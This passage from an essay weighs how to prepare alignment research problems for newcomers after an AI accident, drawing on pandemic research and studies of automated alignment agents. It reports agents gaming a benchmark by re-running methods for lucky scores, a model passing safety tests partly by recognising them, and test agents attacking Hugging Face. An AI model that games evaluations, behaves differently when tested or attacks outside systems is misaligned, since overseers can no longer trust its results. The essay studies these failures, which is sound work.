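Prepared problems can now also lose their value to newcomers because of AI agents, since there is less reason to save a problem for a person if an agent can do it overnight. Weak-to-strong generalization is also an example of this. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem. A month earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an agent that reduces specified safety failures with minimal human help.

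*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the broadest test so far. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train a small open model out of the behaviour. For up to 48 hours, they read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt and shared their results. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data.

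Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, if the model scored 60% before training and 90% after, the method scored 75% (30 ÷ 40). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

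The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to beat it.

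Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't see a result and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the benchmarks and passed the check on general abilities, whereas an agent in that position could change its method. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best of many noisy scores overstates how well that method works. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was.

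Anthropic's most striking figures should be read with similar care. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas 20%, but the 20% is an average across six researchers' ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help either, as thirty runs that began with one did about as well as thirty that didn't. But all the agents had read the published research, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy built on one published technique. So the result suggests that agents can choose among known approaches to a measurable problem without a person's help, but not that they could have done without the people who invented those approaches.

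Running five of the agents for 48 hours cost $960 in model fees, or about $4 an hour each, before the cost of computing power for training. One researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour. A company with a benchmark and a budget would probably give this kind of work to agents before giving it to a thousand newcomers.

### Where the agents failed

Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics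 cards to produce a paper, which the original authors then reviewed.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Most of the study's collaborators hadn't expected the agents to do all the engineering, but they did, including repairing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. The agents started with ideas close to the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. One reviewer called this reasoning "highly non-scientific".

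Criticism didn't improve the papers much. The agents could ask another AI system to review their drafts, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have changed the experiments, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

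The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI system had written the papers. The study also included no human newcomers. A competent engineer with six days, no supervisor and an unfamiliar question might well have received a 1 or a 2. The results show that agents lack some of an experienced researcher's judgement, but most people arriving after an accident would lack it too.

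### What this leaves for people

An accident might reveal a failure that no benchmark measures, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents then have nothing to improve. Before agents could help, people would have to study records of the accident, define the behaviour, and build a test that detects it without the model recognising that it is being tested. People who know the setting where the accident happened could help with this, as they could with writing seeds for Petri. Chen and colleagues hope to automate much of this work too, so it may not need many people for long.

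Checking the agents' work is another job for people. The agents in the August study wrote up 1,601 methods, and reading each for 15 minutes would take about 400 hours. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of them, mostly agents re-running the same method hoping for a lucky score. Newcomers could check for this after a short introduction.

Inexperienced reviewers would be less useful for catching mistakes that AI agents and people both tend to miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such mistakes will occur in some important alignment tasks that lack clear standards of success. A developer could then become confident that a system is safe because of research that looks convincing but is wrong. Adding inexperienced reviewers might make this worse if everyone treated their approval as evidence that the research was right.

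Well-specified problems remain useful for training newcomers. They also remain useful to the field, because agents need clear questions and good benchmarks even more than newcomers do. Benchmarks prepared now may mainly serve agents. They would then be worth preparing even if no influx came, but they would do less to give newcomers something to work on. Their value to the field would also depend on agents being available, and after an accident companies might restrict the models that run them.

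### Ways to keep a list current

The obvious remedy is to give each list a paid maintainer and each problem a review date. At 20 minutes each, checking the 339 numbered problems in Nanda's tracker would take 113 hours, or about three working weeks, so checking them twice a year would take about six weeks. A problem should disappear from the list unless someone renews it, because otherwise readers can't tell a neglected list from a current one. Agents could search for existing solutions, since the agents' literature reviews impressed the reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Arb already publishes its data and invites corrections, which also helps.

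A maintainer can easily remove a solved problem, but deciding that a popular question is the wrong one is much harder and takes an expert. If someone had added sparse autoencoders to Nanda's list in July 2024 and reviewed the entry every six months, they would probably have kept it in January 2025 and removed it in July 2025. A newcomer could still have spent a few months on it after Nanda's team had lost interest, which is bad but better than following a list that nobody had checked since 2022.

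Authors can also write problems that stay useful when models change. Google DeepMind separates the lasting goal, or "North Star", from the "proxy task" that measures progress on today's models. For example, the goal might be to stop models behaving differently in tests, and the task to suppress that difference in one current model. When a new model makes the task useless, the maintainer replaces the task and keeps the goal. The lie-detector problem described earlier would be easy to update this way, because only the four models and the questions would need to change. But somebody still has to write the new task, and this won't help if the goal turns out to be wrong.

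The alternative is to store fewer problems and be ready to write new ones quickly. If a ready problem takes a research lead one day to write, twenty leads could produce a hundred in a week. These problems could take account of the accident, the latest models and whatever agents can already do. But companies and governments might want the same twenty people that week, so the leads would need to agree in advance who writes and who advises.

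Regular practice would make it more realistic to produce a list quickly. MATS mentors already do something similar when they pitch projects to new fellows, and a new cohort starts three times a year. If they published their unused pitches after each round, with a name and an expiry date on each, the field would always have a list less than about four months old. After an accident, leads could start from that list, remove what no longer made sense, and add problems the accident had revealed.

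## What happened to prepared research in real emergencies

Medical researchers have faced the same choice between preparing studies in advance and writing them quickly in an emergency, and in 2020 the UK did both. Several British teams already had studies prepared for a pandemic when COVID-19 arrived, but researchers only began writing the country's most successful trial in March of that year.

### Studies that waited for a pandemic

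The waiting studies came out of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a government funder, paid for new studies quickly. But *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) reports that some finished too late to have much effect on care, because calling for proposals, judging them and getting ethical approval had taken too long. A study with separate funding from 2008 was published within weeks of the first two British cases.

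In 2012 NIHR funded a set of studies in advance. The teams got their permissions, arranged how they would collect data, ran pilots where they could, and then stopped, a state they called hibernation.

Keeping the studies ready took constant work. Research administrators regularly tried to close them because the administrators' systems had no category for a study that was waiting. FLU-CATs, which tested ways for family doctors to decide whom to send to hospital, relied on a record system that fewer and fewer surgeries used, so its team had to add a second one. FluTEST, a telephone survey, had to allow for households that no longer had a landline. The team running ASAP, a steroid trial, rehearsed activating it to find obstacles and named deputies for key staff, including the chief investigator.

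In 2018 the teams were asked to adapt their studies to other new infections. The table shows what happened two years later, according to *The United Kingdom hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020).

| Study | Purpose | Change for COVID-19 | Position in spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FluTEST | Survey the public's knowledge and behaviour | Nothing substantial | Running, the first to start |
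| UKOSS | Follow pregnant women in hospital | Only the disease | Running |
| FLU-CATs | Test tools for hospital referral | Added telephone consultations | Running |
| PAINTED | Compare ways to prioritise emergency patients | Renamed PRIEST, widened to ambulances and other infections | Running after a fast ethics review |
| RTM | Forecast the epidemic | Adapted the flu model | Advising the government |
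| EAVE | Link health records to judge vaccines and drugs | More patients and more kinds of data | Waiting for permissions |
| ISARIC protocol | Collect standard data and samples in hospitals | Already meant for any new infection | Over 3,250 patients by 31 March |
| ASAP | Compare a steroid with a placebo | Became part of the RECOVERY trial | Did not run as designed |
| PIPS | Use blood samples to measure spread in the population | None | Never started |

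Simpson, Thomas and colleagues count eight of the nine as activated. This count is generous because EAVE still lacked permission and ASAP had become part of something else. They also led the studies, and they were writing within weeks of the first lockdown, too early to know how useful most of the results would be. Still, several teams were collecting data when researchers starting a new study would have been looking for funding.

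The failure of PIPS was foreseeable. It depended on the Health Survey for England, an annual household survey, to collect the blood samples, and the 2019 paper had pointed out that the survey would have to continue during a pandemic. Social distancing stopped the survey's fieldwork. A prepared alignment project could fail similarly if it relied on a model that the company withdrew after an accident.

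The ISARIC protocol, from an international consortium, had the fewest problems. Researchers first agreed on it in 2012 as a response to any dangerous new infection, and the UK activated it on 17 January 2020, according to *Long Covid in adults discharged from UK hospitals after Covid-19*. That was about two weeks before the country confirmed its first cases. *Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19* (Docherty, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) reported the first large set of results on 22 May. Researchers had already settled what hospitals should record and obtained ethical approval to record it, without needing to predict which questions would matter in 2020.

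### The trial that nobody had stored

The RECOVERY trial compared possible treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. Its investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, submitted it for approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, according to Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022), in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. On some days in April the trial enrolled more than 400 patients. By 8 June it had 11,303 patients from 176 hospitals, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. On 16 June, 99 days after they began drafting the protocol, the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

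In the trial, 2,104 patients received dexamethasone and 4,321 received only the usual care. The drug cut deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving only oxygen, but didn't help patients who needed neither.

ASAP deserves some of the credit. *Identifying dexamethasone as a lifesaving treatment for ventilated COVID-19 patients*, a case study the University of Nottingham wrote to show the impact of its research, says that RECOVERY adapted its dexamethasone arm from ASAP, the hibernated trial, which had cost £1.66 million. Wei Shen Lim, who led ASAP, joined the RECOVERY team, and RECOVERY kept ASAP's daily dose of 6 milligrams.

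Much of the rest of the trial design changed. ASAP would have given the drug for five days, while RECOVERY gave it for up to ten. ASAP would also have used a placebo to keep patients and doctors from knowing who was getting the steroid, but in RECOVERY they knew. The Nottingham Clinical Trials Unit explains that COVID-19 called for a large trial of several treatments at once.

ASAP, with a target of 2,200 patients, would probably have been too small as well. In RECOVERY, about 23% of patients on dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with about 26% of the others. At those death rates, a trial with two groups of 1,100 would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference in deaths overall. ASAP's investigators couldn't have known this in 2012, and waiting until they knew more about the disease let them join a much better trial.

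It is also doubtful that ASAP made RECOVERY faster. The trial began with three other treatments, hydroxychloroquine, azithromycin and the combination lopinavir-ritonavir, and the NIHR set contained no waiting trial of any of them. Doctors disputed the value of steroids at the time, and ASAP may have made it more likely that someone would test one, and at a sensible dose. That benefit is separate from speed and could be worth far more than £1.66 million.

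The speed came mainly from people and institutions that already existed. On 16 March the Department of Health and Social Care told NIHR-funded staff to prioritise nationally sponsored COVID-19 research, and NIHR's research network then paused setting up most other studies, according to *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK*. The nurses and doctors who enrolled patients already knew how to run trials. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, a review of how countries organised their pandemic research, also credits the networks the UK had built since 2006.

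This favours the proposal in the last section to practise writing new problems quickly, though the RECOVERY team could write a protocol in four days because they had spent their careers running large trials. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a wider range of projects ready for the next pandemic, either hibernated or already running and easy to adapt, without preferring one approach.

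### What a surge of money bought

The US stimulus of 2009 gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH) about $10 billion to spend within two years. NIH used part of it for Challenge Grants. It named 15 broad areas for the grants, and its institutes added hundreds of specific topics, producing something very like an open-problem list. Researchers had about eight weeks to apply for up to $1 million over two years.

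NIH received more than 20,000 applications. It had expected to make a few hundred awards and made roughly 800, so about 4% of applications succeeded. If each proposal took two weeks to write, applicants spent about 800 working years on the competition, nearly all of it on proposals that NIH rejected. NIH also had to recruit thousands of outside reviewers at short notice.

The response shows how quickly a funded list of topics can attract proposals. It is only weak evidence that applicants changed direction, because many could probably find a topic among the hundreds listed that was close to their existing work.

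The stimulus money also funded ordinary proposals that had just missed the usual cut-off, and there is better evidence on how these turned out. Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015) compared 165 such grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute with 458 that had met the cut-off. The stimulus grants were smaller and shorter and produced fewer papers, but their citation impact per million dollars was about the same. These projects were shovel-ready, since the researchers had written the proposals before the money existed and knew how to carry them out. The 41 shortlisted teams that UK AISI turned down may be the closest equivalent in alignment, and funding them after an accident would be much faster than opening a new call.

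A longer test began in 2004, when California committed $3 billion over ten years to stem-cell research. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* compares the state's output with that of a "synthetic" California, a weighted mix of other places chosen to resemble the state before the policy. By that comparison, the money increased the number of stem-cell papers by 20%, a modest gain for such a large sum, with little sign that their average quality changed. California already had plenty of biologists who could supervise the people it hired.

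### The cost of changing field

An influx into alignment would require researchers to move further from their own subjects than most of these grants did. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measures how much researchers' work suffers when they make such moves.

They compared the journals each new paper cited with those its authors had cited in earlier work. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 0 if the mix of journals is identical and 1 if the lists have no journal in common. For example, if a scientist has always cited two journals equally, and their next paper cites one of those and one new journal equally, the paper scores 0.5.

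The study covered about 26 million papers and counted a paper as high-impact if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. Of the papers from 2020 that stayed closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those that moved furthest from it. The gap has grown over five decades. It could exist because weaker researchers change topics more often, so the team also looked at scientists whom outside events had pushed into changing topics, such as those who had been building on work that was later retracted. Changing topics was associated with lower impact for them too.

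COVID-19 was a much larger push, drawing in scientists from many fields, often far from their usual subjects. Papers about the disease were cited far more than other papers of the time, but among the COVID-19 papers, those by scientists who had moved further did worse. Sudden interest in a subject can therefore hide the penalty for changing subjects without removing it. After an AI accident, hurried alignment papers might also get a lot of attention whether or not they were useful.

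In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but wrote that the paper had under-explored the benefits of pivoting, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result. The first objection matters most for alignment, because society may gain from a scientist's move to a neglected problem even if the scientist's own papers get fewer citations.

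Papers furthest from their researchers' earlier work were about 30% as likely to be high-impact as those closest to it. That looks much better than what *Reshaping the AI Industry* assumed for newcomers to alignment, which was 5% of a specialist's rate. But the 30% figure excludes everyone who changed fields and never published, and many of the papers probably had a co-author who knew the new field. An influx with few research leads would lack those co-authors.

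*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used NIH data on grants for requested topics and found that money can persuade scientists to change topic, but that even a small change takes substantial funding. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the working-paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers calls a change of that size "a qualitatively small difference". At that price, moving 100 scientists would cost $100 million a year, two and a half times what Open Philanthropy set aside for its whole 2025 call.

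Getting researchers to switch to alignment might cost less than getting biomedical scientists to change topics. Biomedical scientists often have laboratories full of specialised equipment and staff, while a machine-learning researcher can mostly keep the same computers. An accident would also give people a non-financial reason to move. Myers adds that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than cover the extra cost. But a biologist or an economist who took up alignment would be moving much further than one standard deviation.

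### After the AI incidents of 2026

The closest AI has come to such an emergency was in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and in the months that followed. During those months, OpenAI and Anthropic reported further misbehaviour by their models, and OpenAI paused some of its training more than once. If accidents can lead people to take up alignment research, there should be some sign of it by now.

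The largest reported move was at Anthropic, which said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is half the earlier estimate of 300 technical safety researchers in the whole field. But these jobs aren't alignment research. Product engineers already know much of what the jobs require, and the company presumably had a backlog of work for them. The pivot penalty is a reason to prefer this kind of move when time is short, since it keeps people close to what they are good at.

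Reports about OpenAI suggest that, if anything, its safety staff shrank. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 17 August 2026) described the end of a team that assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. Its members may have continued the same work elsewhere in the company, so the number of people doing it may not have fallen. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reported that in one week in the autumn David Robinson resigned and OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Robinson had overseen the safety reports on 12 of OpenAI's major launches.

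Mowshowitz also describes a growing group of AI company employees who have quit in protest. An accident can therefore push experienced people out of the companies where they had the best access to models, just when newcomers would need their advice. Some who leave may supervise others at independent organisations, but without that access.

None of this shows an influx into alignment research, though it may be too early to see one. MATS closed applications for its autumn cohort on 7 June, a month before the attack, so the next round will be the first in which applicants could be responding to it. UK AISI had also dropped its plan for a second round of grants that summer, so people who wanted to move into the field had one fewer place to apply. An easy way to check whether interest rose would be to compare applications to MATS and ARENA before and after July.

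The people who responded may also have concluded that alignment research wasn't what the companies lacked. Robinson wants the companies to use the safety expertise of other industries. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. People with that experience could quickly start on work close to their old jobs, such as finding places where one human error would get past every safeguard. Most plans for an influx leave them out and concentrate on machine-learning researchers.

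In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson called alignment itself a problem of science rather than engineering. He said the obstacle was that "we don't know how" to do it, not a lack of resources or effort. If he is right, moving another 150 engineers into alignment would achieve little at first. Bringing in scientists might still make sense, since they are trained to work on unsolved scientific problems, but they would need longer than an emergency is likely to allow.

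### Where the comparisons break down

The specialists who had designed the hibernated British studies ran them themselves, and most of the extra staff did work they already knew. Nothing in the pandemic shows how well newcomers do with problems that someone else has written.

The UK government could also tell researchers what to work on. Simpson, Beever and colleagues describe how, without such direction, research on the Ebola outbreak in West Africa started late and groups then competed with one another, which left several trials too small to succeed. Even within RECOVERY, the four treatments competed for patients, and the data monitoring committee had to consider whether to stop one early so that more people could join another. Alignment has no comparable authority, so nobody could stop a thousand newcomers from dividing themselves among 500 small projects.

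Alignment researchers have one large advantage over clinical researchers because they don't have to wait for patients. The RECOVERY trial needed nearly three months and 176 hospitals to reach its result on dexamethasone. Anyone with a suitable model and enough computing power can run 6,000 test conversations in an afternoon, and run them again the next day with one thing changed.

The ISARIC protocol may be the easiest part of the pandemic response to copy, because it required agreement only on what to record. AI companies could decide now which logs to keep after an accident, what form the records will take, and which outside researchers may read them. New researchers could then start with evidence from the accident itself.

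RECOVERY could use its evidence quickly because everyone agreed on what to measure. Its main outcome was whether a patient was still alive after 28 days. By mid-May the investigators knew that about a quarter of patients were dying, so they could calculate that comparing 2,000 patients on a drug with 4,000 on usual care would give a 90% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths.

Alignment researchers can seldom do that calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on Anthropic's older tests, which would be an excellent result in a drug trial, but the score depended partly on the model recognising the tests. Nobody knows the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because suppressing one direction inside it may not remove all of its awareness of its situation. Newcomers to a problem like this would have to work out what to measure before they could find out whether any treatment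 worked.
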